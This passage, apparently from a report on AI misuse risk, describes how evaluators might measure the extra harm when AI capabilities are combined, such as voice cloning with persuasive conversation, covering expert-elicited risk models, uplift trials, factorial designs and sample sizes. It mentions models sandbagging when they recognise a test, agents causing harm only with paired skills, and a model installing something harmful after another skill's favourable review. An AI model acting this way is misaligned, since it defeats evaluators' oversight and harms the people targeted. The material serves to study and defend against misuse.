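For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which allowed a direct comparison, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. Multiplying the factors widened the gap, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

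To combine the estimates, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert had given, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a range of possible annual harm. Drawing all the values from the same expert keeps related estimates together, since someone who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect those attackers to do more damage.

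### What the estimates showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher if attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than if they had no AI. It was higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Given how far models have advanced since October 2025, the estimates for the hypothetical system may now be more relevant.

Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall was an artefact of the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and left out the rare, very costly attacks that raised the average in the estimates without AI. The average could therefore fall even if a typical attack was no less harmful.

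No single factor explained most of the uplift across the scenarios. Some increases came mainly from more attackers and others from a higher success rate or more damage per attack. A test that measures only whether a model completes an attack would therefore miss part of the danger, including any increase in the number of attackers.

The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the models can still help people compare risks and decide which to address first. That is reasonable for the overall direction, but a ranking of the scenarios needs almost as much caution as the numbers, because it depends mainly on one language model's judgement.

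### Can hacking scores say anything about persuasion?

The largest uplift was in phishing by amateurs, the scenario closest to impersonation fraud, but the benchmarks are least relevant to that scenario. The researchers found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, so they used Cybench and BountyBench and assumed that technical scores would give some indication of other abilities.

The simulated experts justified their phishing estimates by pointing out that AI can gather information about people and write personalised emails. This is plausible, since automated research raised the click rate in the university phishing experiment, but neither benchmark tests those abilities. The phishing estimate could therefore rise if a developer improved a model's hacking but not its conversation skills. Because a voice-cloning product can't solve hacking puzzles, even a large improvement in one wouldn't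 change the estimate.

A hacking score gives some information about a general-purpose model's other abilities, since developers often improve many of them at once. But a model can score differently even on closely related measures. In the petition experiments, how much a chatbot changed people's opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it got. A hacking score, which measures how well a model finds software flaws, is a much more distant substitute for either measure.

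Adding a persuasion benchmark would help, but experts would have to make many more estimates. Each factor in the SaferAI models currently depends on one benchmark. If it depended on two, with five levels each, an expert would have to consider 25 combinations of scores instead of five levels. For ten factors, that means 250 estimates per round instead of 50. The extra estimates would let an expert record that persuasion matters more when an AI model is also good at hacking. Without them, the modelers would have to assume how the two capabilities interact. The researchers suggest asking only about the combinations most likely to matter.

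The risk from new kinds of attack is even harder to estimate. If nobody currently attempts an attack, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero. Researchers would have to guess how many people would start. Yet one of the main reasons to study combinations is that they could make previously impossible attacks practical.

### A profile instead of a score

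Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, avoid some of these difficulties by not producing a single number. They tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and gave each a profile with an entry for each of three stages:

- what the model knows about the subject
- how well it keeps refusing when a user applies pressure over several messages
- how usable its harmful answers are, together with how often it gives none

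The last entry needs both the answer rate and the average severity. Suppose one model answers 5% of harmful requests, with an average severity of 60 out of 100, and another answers 50%, with an average severity of 40. The first model's answers are more harmful on average, but the second has a higher expected severity per request (20 points compared with 3).

Jin and colleagues don't add the three entries together, because they use different units and a model that does badly at one stage may do well at another. Across the 12 models, the correlations between stages ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, which is too weak for one entry to replace the others, although 12 models are too few to measure the correlations precisely. Scores for resisting pressure ranged from 60.2 to 99.6 out of 100, while the severity of harmful answers varied by only 8.6 points. The models therefore differed more in how readily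 they gave harmful answers than in how severe those answers were.

The scores are better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any one of them is. An AI judge scored the conversations about 24 points higher than three human experts did, and the harmful answers about 18 points higher. Its rankings were broadly similar to theirs, so Jin and colleagues use it only for rankings.

A profile shows a regulator where two models differ, but someone still has to decide which is more dangerous. If one model can supply more knowledge and the other refuses fewer requests, that decision depends on whether the attacker lacks knowledge or only needs a model that will comply.

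FUSE also excludes multimodal output and long autonomous tasks, so it can't assess an automated impostor. Evaluators could build a similar profile with separate entries for how closely a voice resembles its target, how often listeners comply, and how reliably the system uses the access it gains. They would also have to test the complete call, since separate entries can't show how the capabilities interact.

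### Comparing the methods

| Method | Data needed | Main cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for pairs (Wisakanto and colleagues) | Expert judgement and any available test results | Hours of work that grow with the number of pairs | Combinations nobody imagines; changes too small to alter a risk level |
| Bottleneck analysis (Rodriguez and colleagues) | Records of past attacks and estimates of their costs | A realistic test for each expensive stage | New kinds of attack; cheap stages where attacks often fail |
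| Quantitative models (SaferAI) | Crime statistics, benchmark scores and expert estimates | 50 estimates per expert in each round for one scenario | Abilities without a benchmark; defenders' responses |
| Stage profile (Jin and colleagues) | Exam questions, test conversations and harmful requests | More than 5,000 responses from each model | How the stages combine; voice, video and long tasks |

Assessors could use several of these methods in sequence. They might first search for pairs and find that voice cloning and persuasive conversation may be dangerous together. They could then check records of past frauds to see whether either capability removes a real bottleneck, as automated conversation might in the Myanmar scam operation. Only combinations that passed both checks would justify the expense of a full quantitative model.

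That model would still need a believable figure for how much the combination raises the success rate. Asking more experts won't produce one if none of them has seen the combination tested. SaferAI's researchers would prefer controlled trials that measure success with and without AI, but these are expensive, can't cover systems that don't exist yet, and are impractical for some attacks.

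## How can an experiment measure the uplift from a combination?

The most direct way to measure compositional uplift is to compare four groups: one with neither capability, one with each capability alone, and one with both. This takes far more participants than testing whether AI helps at all. Detecting a modest interaction between two capabilities can take several thousand people, so a small team has to choose which comparisons to run.

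### The ordinary uplift trial

An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI system and gives both groups the same task and the same amount of time. Random assignment means the groups should differ in skill and motivation only by chance, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that is a good example of the design. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that represent the main steps of making a virus. About half could use only the internet. The others could use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safety filters switched off.

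Several precautions made the comparison fair. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, so inexperience was less likely to hide the models' value. Software blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices, and only four of its 76 members later reported using any. Two couriers collected and shuffled the samples, so the assessors didn't know which group each came from. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, which kept them from choosing a more flattering one afterwards.

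Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. However, the AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

This result leaves open whether AI provided any uplift. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, puts the AI group's completion rate between 0.24 and 2.62 times the other group's, so AI could have more than doubled the rate. But the data count against a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be designed to detect. They recommend *equivalence testing*, in which researchers decide in advance how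 much uplift would matter and then check whether the data rule it out.

Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a third condition, in which the AI system works alone. If the system does as well as people using AI, those people may only be passing on its answers. This condition separates the person's contribution from the model's, but doesn't separate the contributions of the model's different capabilities.

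### Which capability did the work?

The laboratory trial varied only access to AI, which included written instructions, answers to follow-up questions and analysis of photographs. If the AI group had done much better, the trial couldn't have shown which of these helped.

Usage records can't settle whether image analysis helped, because participants chose when to upload images. About 60% of the AI group uploaded images, and those who uploaded more weren't significantly more successful at growing cells. But those who were struggling may have uploaded more often. To measure the effect of image analysis, the researchers would have had to switch it off for a random half of the AI group.

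An extra capability can also hinder users. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Early volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video, sound and text, but generally found it distracting and relied on the text. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. These problems seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to a text interface with a different model, but because they changed both at once, we can't tell which change helped.

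Uplift can also depend on when someone gets the AI. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to plan simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had an AI model from the start, and another had only a search engine. A third group planned without the model on the first day, then used it to revise its plans on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological scenarios.

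This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day could have come partly from the extra time. A fourth group that revised with only a search engine would have shown how much of the improvement came from that time.

### Testing all four conditions

A *factorial trial* varies two or more things and tests every combination. In a study of phone impersonation, capability A could be a clone of a voice the participant knows, and capability B could be a language model that replies to whatever the participant says. The attack succeeds if the participant agrees to a harmless request. The success rates in the table are invented.

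| Group | Voice | Conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Unfamiliar | Fixed script | 10% |
| A only | Cloned | Fixed script | 15% |
| B only | Unfamiliar | Language model | 15% |
| Both | Cloned | Language model | 25% |

The compositional uplift is 25 − 15 − 15 + 10 = 5 percentage points, because the cloned voice adds 10 points to a call with a language model and 5 points to a call with a fixed script.

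The calls have to be alike in every other way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving every group the same interface apart from the AI feature under test. For phone calls, that means the same sound quality, request and calling number. Otherwise, the effect of a clearer line might be mistaken for an effect of the cloned voice.

All four groups should also take part over the same period, because AI products change. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 on day 28. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one of the 16 uplift researchers interviewed had noticed the same model refusing more requests as the project went on. If the "both" group took part a month after the others, the effect of such a change could be mistaken for an interaction.

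The right baseline depends on what attackers can already do. Fraudsters can clone voices, so someone assessing a new conversational model may care most about the difference between "A only" and "both". In the example, the model adds 10 points for a fraudster who has a cloned voice, twice as much as for one who doesn't.

An ablation requires less testing when a system has many parts. Researchers start with the complete system and remove one capability at a time, so four capabilities take five conditions, compared with 16 in a full factorial trial. But an ablation leaves out the conditions needed to calculate compositional uplift. In the example, removing either capability lowers the success rate by 10 points. These losses add up to 20 points, but the complete system is only 15 points better than the baseline. The sum is too high because it counts the 5-point interaction twice.

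### How many people it takes

Suppose each group has 200 people. The *standard error* of the interaction, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is:

√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 200] = 0.052, or 5.2 points

An estimated interaction of 5 points would therefore have a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 15, so the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. They also couldn't rule out an interaction of 10 points or more.

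A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With 200 people per group, the power to detect this interaction is only about 16%. Researchers usually want at least 80%, which requires the true effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error. The number of people needed in each group is then:

2.8² × 0.5325 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,700

The figure 0.5325 is the sum inside the brackets of the previous formula. With four groups, the trial would need nearly 7,000 people.

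The average effect of the cloned voice is much easier to detect. The voice adds 5 points with a script and 10 points with a language model, for an average of 7.5 points. Researchers can estimate this average by comparing all 400 people who heard the clone with all 400 who didn't. The standard error is 2.6 points, and the power is about 83%.

An interaction is harder to measure than an average effect because it is the difference between two effects, each estimated from only half the participants. Its standard error is twice as large, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many people. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the same rule. In the example, the interaction is also smaller than the average effect, so detecting it takes nine times as many people.

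A trial needs four times as many people each time the size of the interaction halves. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives total sample sizes of 664, 2,656 and 10,624 for progressively smaller interactions.

Existing uplift studies are far too small to detect the 5-point interaction reliably. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, none would have had an 80% chance of detecting it. The median study had 110 participants, only three had more than 1,000, and the largest had nearly 5,000.

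Either of two stricter standards would raise the requirement to about 2,800 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* puts more weight on avoiding false alarms and generally recommends stronger statistical evidence before researchers announce a new effect. For decisions about safeguards, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument, since a developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard later but can't undo a catastrophe.

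Showing that a pair's effect is larger than multiplying the separate effects would predict takes even more people. In the example, each capability multiplies the success rate by 1.5, which predicts 22.5% for the pair. Researchers would need about 16,500 people per group to distinguish 25% from that prediction. For decisions about preventing harm, they can usually skip this test and use the additive scale.

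A small factorial trial can still detect a very strong interaction between two capabilities, even if it can't measure a modest one. If the success rates were 1%, 1%, 1% and 40%, the same calculation would give only about 15 people per group, though the formula is rough for such small groups.

### An ablation on AI agents

Sample size is much less of a problem when the experiment needs no human participants. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents with pairs of add-on skills. It ran nine models on 150 cases in a simulated environment, with five attempts at each case. Every model ran under all four conditions. The table shows how often six of the models caused a harmful outcome.

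| Model | Neither skill | First only | Second only | Both | Compositional uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | 91.5% | +90.0 points |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 75.5% | +73.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 48.1% | +46.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 4.4% | +3.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 1.3% | −0.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% | −1.2 points |

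Testing either skill alone would have missed almost all the danger from DeepSeek-V4. Having both skills made no meaningful difference for Claude Opus 4.6, since 1.7% and 1.3% amount to about 13 and 10 harmful outcomes in 750 attempts.

Xie and colleagues counted an outcome as harmful only if the agent found something in one step and acted on it in another, which normally requires both skills. This definition almost guarantees an AND relation, so the near-zero rates for single skills are less informative than they look. The more useful finding is that models with the same two skills ranged from no harmful outcomes to more than 90%.

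We can't be sure why the Claude models did so well. Even when the researchers explicitly told the agents to use both skills, Opus 4.6 caused harm only 4.1% of the time. It may have refused, or it may have failed to carry out the steps. A developer needs to know which, because someone might get around a refusal but can't easily supply an ability the model lacks.

A good result with one combination also doesn't mean a model is safe with others. Opus 4.5 caused no harm in the first test when it had both skills. In a second test, it received a request to install something harmful. It never complied when the request came alone, but always did when another skill had first produced a favourable security review.

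### Testing the whole attack

Some combinations matter only over a complete attack. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes "threat simulation" tests that cover a large part of an attack from start to finish. Their main advantage is that evaluators don't need to know in advance which stage is the bottleneck. According to the report, tests of a single bottleneck usually examine one model at a time and can miss cases where two models' strengths complement each other.

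An end-to-end test can use the four conditions of a factorial trial, but it yields little information about the late stages because few attempts reach them. In the three-stage fraud, where the chances of success are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, about 40 of 200 attempts would pass the first stage. Only about 12 would reach the final stage, the payment check, and about six would pass it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. All 200 attempts would then provide evidence about the payment check. But starting everyone afresh removes the effects of earlier stages, such as an employee who is already suspicious by the time the payment request arrives. A team could test most participants in segments and put a smaller group through the whole attack to see whether the segment results predict its outcome.

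Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that uplift studies should focus on detailed observation, because people and circumstances vary too much for formal statistical tests. Their pilot had only ten participants, and observation is the better way to discover why people get stuck. But observation can't show whether two capabilities together raise the success rate by 5 points or not at all, so a study of combinations still needs enough people to compare success rates.

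Cyber ranges already test attacks from end to end, and evaluators could add simulated staff to them. Evaluators could then give the attacking model access to the staff in half the runs and to a particular hacking tool in half, so that it had both in a quarter of the runs. This would show what social engineering adds to hacking, which AISI's range couldn't test.

### Choosing a safe substitute task

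Researchers can't ask people to steal money or make a dangerous virus, so they need a harmless task that requires similar abilities. Romero-Severson and colleagues list five requirements. The task should be safe even when people make mistakes, hard enough that few succeed without AI, and similar to what a real attacker would have to do. It should also divide into separate segments and have results that don't depend on an observer's opinion.

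A task that is too easy or too hard can hide uplift. In the Los Alamos pilot, one of five people without AI and three of five with it finished at the first attempt, but staff helped participants who got stuck, and the researchers judged the task too easy to reveal much uplift. In the larger laboratory trial, the core tasks were so hard that almost nobody finished them. In a factorial trial, a task that is too easy can also make an interaction look negative, because the second capability has little room to improve the result.

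Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether a substitute is realistic. Experts would score the substitute and the real task on features such as complexity and the time and expertise required, then calculate how similar the two are. Researchers would also measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to find out how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. This would be better than relying on intuition, but those pairs could include only safe tasks, so researchers would still have to assume that the pattern holds for dangerous ones.

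The proposed standard is also unclear. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest in one place that a substitute should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, but in another they accept a correlation of 0.25, which means explaining only about 6% of the variation. A substitute that met only the weaker standard would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

A substitute for fraud should give participants something to lose. The experiment with automated scam calls used an invented password, which people have little reason to protect. A researcher could instead give participants a code and tell them that they will lose part of their bonus if they reveal it to an outsider. Everyone could still receive the full bonus afterwards. The stakes would remain much lower than in a company payment, but participants would have a reason to hesitate.

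### Simulated and real targets

AI agents can play the victims at very little cost. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested piloting the experiment with agents to find confusing instructions or unintended shortcuts before people take part. Paskov and colleagues advise against replacing people with agents, because agents may behave differently.

Simulations of impersonation are particularly likely to mislead. If the simulated employee is an agent that reads a transcript, a cloned voice can't affect it, so the experiment can't show any uplift from the voice. An agent that receives the call's audio avoids this problem, but it still lacks a real employee's memories of the executive and fear of being fired.

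Simulated targets are more useful for deciding which combinations to test on people. If a pair of capabilities produces a large interaction across several different simulated employees, it is a good candidate for a human trial. A team could also run the same four conditions on a small number of people and compare the results with the simulated ones. With 20 people per group, however, the comparison would reveal only a serious mismatch.

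### Consent and debriefing

The volunteers in both laboratory studies gave written consent, and an ethics board approved each study in advance. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend such a review even where the law doesn't require one. In the larger trial, participants could withdraw without losing pay for time already spent, and an advisory board considered the risks of publishing the results.

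Consent is more complicated when an experiment depends on deception, because telling participants to expect an impostor makes the test unrealistic. In the scam-call experiment, a warning more than halved the share of participants who revealed a secret.

A reasonable compromise is to ask for consent in two steps. Participants would first agree to join a study whose purpose is partly hidden and that may involve unexpected contact. Soon after the call, a researcher would explain the deception and let them withdraw their data. In this *debriefing*, the researcher should make clear that nobody lost any money and that many people comply with such calls. The researcher could also teach participants to check a request by calling back on a known number.

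Researchers also need consent from the person whose voice they clone, and they should delete the clone after the study. If the participants are a company's employees, managers should see only group results, since employees may feel unable to refuse and could fear punishment for failing.

These protections limit what a study can measure. An ethics board might reasonably reject a call that uses a clone of a relative's voice to pretend the relative is in danger, so the results wouldn't cover some of the most frightening frauds. They also wouldn't cover people the researchers excluded as too vulnerable, although criminals may target them.

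### Why a test can underestimate the danger

A model may do badly in a test because the evaluators set it up badly. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to distinguish a real limit from a problem that an attacker could easily fix, such as poor instructions or a faulty tool. They should also test a version of the model that rarely refuses, because attackers may find ways around refusals. Results should have an expiry date, since people often discover better ways to use a model after its release.

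In a factorial trial, a poor connection between components can hide an interaction. A speech system might work well with a fixed script and a language model in text, but a long delay could ruin the calls that use both. In the worked example, if the delay spoils one in five of the combined calls that would otherwise have succeeded, the rate for "both" falls from 25% to 20% and the compositional uplift falls from 5 points to zero. Pauses caused similar problems for the automated scam caller.

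A model might also recognise that it is in a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating tests with varied instructions and looking for erratic results on similar tasks. Evaluators could compare results from an obvious test with results from one that closely resembles ordinary use. A model may recognise a test more easily when it has a phone line, a cloned voice and an order to obtain a password than when it has only one of these. Sandbagging would then again lower the result for "both".

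Participants' inexperience can have the same effect. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the trial measured how novices used the models after four hours of training, not the most the models could do for them. An attacker might practise for months and get more help from the same models.

Other errors lead to overestimates. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, a study usually gives participants a clear goal and the necessary equipment, while a real attacker would have to work out the goal and obtain the equipment. Evaluators should therefore list both the obstacles their test removes and the ways it might hold the model back.

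### An order of work for a small team

A team with a limited budget can start with cheap tests and pay for a study with human participants only when its result could change a decision.

1. Choose one attack and two capabilities. Write down what attackers can do already, how success will be measured and how much extra success would justify a safeguard. Register this plan before collecting any data. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register for plans that are too sensitive to publish.

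2. Test each capability separately. If neither helps with any stage of the attack, look for a plausible reason why they would help together before going further.

3. Build the combined system and make sure it works. Have a skilled operator try it on an easy case, and fix delays or broken tools before judging the model.

4. Run all four conditions against simulated targets. Hundreds of runs cost little, and they should reveal any interaction as large as DeepSeek-V4's. Read some of the records to find out whether failures were refusals or mistakes.

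5. Get ethical approval, then try the task on 20 or 30 people. If almost everyone or almost no one succeeds, change the difficulty.

6. Compare "both" with "neither" first. At the rates in the worked example, about 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point difference. This won't show whether the capabilities interact, but it will show whether the complete system is more dangerous than existing tools.

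7. Add the two single-capability groups if the next decision depends on them, for example if a developer could restrict voice cloning but not conversation. With 200 people in each of the four groups, the team can estimate the average effect of each capability and detect a very large interaction. It should publish all four success rates with their confidence intervals, so that other teams can combine them with their own results.

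## How strong are the arguments for and against special concern?

Few experiments have measured how much combining capabilities adds when the targets are people, so both sides argue from partial evidence. The best argument for special concern is that testing capabilities separately can miss a danger that arises when they are combined. The strongest counterargument is that AI barely helps with the hardest stages of many crimes. Both arguments can be right, because they may apply to different attacks.

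### Do separate tests miss joint dangers?

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that company safety frameworks overlook interactions among capabilities, and that risks often arise when capabilities interact unexpectedly. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

In the experiment on pairs of add-on skills, one AI model was harmful almost only when it had both skills, which shows that testing each skill separately can miss harm that comes from combining them.

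The best reply is that capabilities tend to improve together. Jackson and colleagues expect a model that is good at writing malicious software to be good at avoiding detection too. If so, a developer who acts on a model's highest score will usually catch the dangerous combinations. But capabilities can also be uneven, as in GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at exploiting software flaws than at evading detection. And if capabilities do improve together, a model just below one threshold is probably just below several others, which is when separate thresholds work worst.

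The argument therefore justifies testing some combinations, but it doesn't show that most of them are dangerous.

Combinations of separate models raise a related concern. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) reported that testing models one at a time can miss harm that a set of models makes possible. No developer can test its product alongside every other model, including those that don't exist yet, which is a good reason not to blame one developer for every combination. But a government institute could reduce this gap in testing by running tests on new models alongside a few of the most capable ones that anyone can download.

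### Are there too many combinations to test?

Even if all this is right, testing combinations could still be a poor use of money because their number grows so quickly. Jackson and colleagues warn that estimating how each pair of parameters in a risk model interacts can add so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose, and workshop participants worried that extra detail would give a false sense of accuracy. An evaluation team that divided its time among dozens of pairs might also do worse work on the most dangerous single capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

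This objection is strong against an exhaustive search but much weaker against a short list of combinations drawn from credible attacks. Testing even a short list costs money that could pay for other tests, so evaluators still have to decide which tests are more useful.

Developers can also argue that end-to-end tests already cover combinations, but in doing so they accept that combinations matter and address only how to test them. The practical problem is that realistic evaluations are often slow and costly, especially if they need many qualified participants, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The paper adds that companies often under-investigate how much their models help people, including in cyberattacks.

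End-to-end tests of hacking combined with planning can use simulated networks, which need no human participants, so these tests are likely to come long before end-to-end tests of a cloned voice combined with persuasion.

### Can one system replace a criminal team?

A complicated crime usually takes several people. Each wants a share of the money, can make mistakes and might go to the police. If one AI system could handle every stage, a single person with a motive could commit the crime without accomplices.

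Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that AI agents could "do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers." Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, the cases include a lone activist who targeted European political parties.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes a broader version of the argument in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He writes that doctors and engineers could do terrible harm but rarely do, partly because their long training also teaches them an ethical code. People who get the same abilities from AI skip that training.

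*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) makes the most detailed sceptical case. It draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground cybercrime forums and chat channels, and follows developments up to mid-2026. It found that technical skill matters little in most cybercrime, because criminals already copy or buy ready-made tools. AI coding assistants mostly helped people who were already skilled, while beginners got little from them. Many newcomers wanted the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge.

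These findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. Hughes and colleagues also think technical skill isn't what is scarce. The two sources disagree about whether AI can already do the orchestration. Hughes's team found almost no forum discussion of using AI agents to run the logistics of cybercrime, whereas CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as saying that AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations in its 2026 report.

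The two sources also cover different people. Hughes and colleagues concede that they can learn little about invitation-only groups from open forums. Anthropic sees only its own users, and it chose which cases to publish. One person can clearly do more with AI than before, but neither source shows how often one person now replaces a team.

Replacing accomplices with a commercial model also creates a new source of evidence. Hughes and colleagues point out that police could use chatbot services to monitor users. Police could not do this if the criminal ran a model on their own computer.

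### Do criminals already have what they need?

A fraudster can already buy a cloned voice from one supplier and a script from another. Hughes and colleagues describe a mature market in which groups specialise in different stages of an attack and sell their work as a service. On this view, a system that combines the stages adds little to what fraudsters can already do.

One forum user's account shows that people can combine AI capabilities themselves. In early 2025, this person described selling fake intimate content under an invented identity. They answered messages in a cloned voice, faked verification photos and occasionally made a live deepfake video call. They said the voice messages helped people trust them. But they had built up the business gradually, buying a computer and software as the money came in.

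A ready-made system would let other people skip those steps. Hughes and colleagues call this hypothetical product a "crime-gang-in-a-box" and accept that it could cause something close to a step change in cybercrime.

Speed can matter too, even if the methods stay the same. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that attackers now start scanning for newly announced software flaws within minutes, often before security teams have finished reading the announcement. So the argument that criminals already have the tools is good when applied to organised gangs, but much weaker when applied to people who would never have put the tools together.

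### Are the hardest stages somewhere else?

Hughes and colleagues also argue that the dull work of administration, dealing with customers and turning stolen assets into usable money holds most cybercriminals back more than writing code ever did. In 2026, forum users often announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. TechRadar's *Hackers are using AI to launch so many attacks* reports that some attackers are too busy to collect their ransoms. If that is common, making intrusions easier won't bring in much more money.

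Potential victims adapt as well. Forum users who run romance frauds said that people had grown wary of automated messages, and complained that some potential victims now talk to romantic chatbots instead. For biological and nuclear weapons, the remaining obstacles are physical. As CSIS points out, AI can't supply enriched uranium or specialised facilities.

The best reply is that bottlenecks differ between crimes and can shift. In the Myanmar scam operation, most staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, which a language model can do. AI may also ease some of the dull stages. Hughes and colleagues expect ordinary business software for finance and administration to help criminals too.

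The strongest argument against special concern is that a particular attack may be limited by a stage that the combined capabilities don't improve. If the hard part of a fraud is moving the money, for example, a better voice and a better script may together achieve almost nothing. The argument fails as a general claim about AI and crime, because nobody has shown that the same stage limits every attack.

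### Cheaper attacks, and more of them

In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue that AI doesn't have to be better than an expert to be dangerous. It could work faster, on a larger scale or across a wider range of tasks, and so make rare expertise available to ordinary criminals.

A simple calculation shows why cost matters. An attack is profitable on average if:

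probability of success × payout > cost of an attempt

Suppose 1% of tailored attacks on companies succeed. If each attack takes skilled people weeks and costs $10,000, the payout from a success has to exceed $1 million for the attacks to be profitable. If an AI system cuts the cost to $200, the payout only has to exceed $20,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how automation could make it profitable to target small companies with the kind of attack that only large ones face today.

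Hughes and colleagues' best counterargument is saturation, meaning that a flood of cheap scams could make each one less profitable. People who earned money from low-quality websites similarly reported falling income, and used language models to produce more pages to make up for it. But lower profits per scam wouldn't necessarily help victims, because many more attempts could still cause more harm in total.

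John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI gives a different reason for calm in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, written after an Anthropic report of August 2025. Halstead says that cyberattacks haven't historically done much damage by global standards. The costliest may have been NotPetya, at $10 billion, and very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions. This is useful evidence about how much damage a single attack tends to do, but weaker evidence about a future with many more attacks. The Binance theft has also since cost $6.3 billion by itself.

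Sceptics are right to distrust many of the figures for AI crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* describes a report from MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security, which claimed that AI enabled 80% of ransomware attacks. Several prominent security researchers rejected the report, and its publishers temporarily withdrew it. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, accuses influential commentators of mixing different kinds of incident to raise fear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted by Barnold Law (2026), says that AI-enabled scams and fraud are well documented but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited.

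There is much better evidence that some attacks have become cheaper than that total losses have risen. Researchers have produced tailored phishing emails for about three cents each, but nobody knows how much more money such emails now bring in.

### Do failures add up?

Long attacks give AI many chances to fail. In *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026), Selena Larson of the security company Proofpoint says that attackers who rely on AI make many mistakes and show little sign of greater sophistication. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic's model sometimes invented login details, which the company called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of a route to catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole route.

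Newer models have weakened this argument as it applies to hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on AISI's hardest cyber range, although that network had no active defenders. A criminal who fails to hack one company can also try another.

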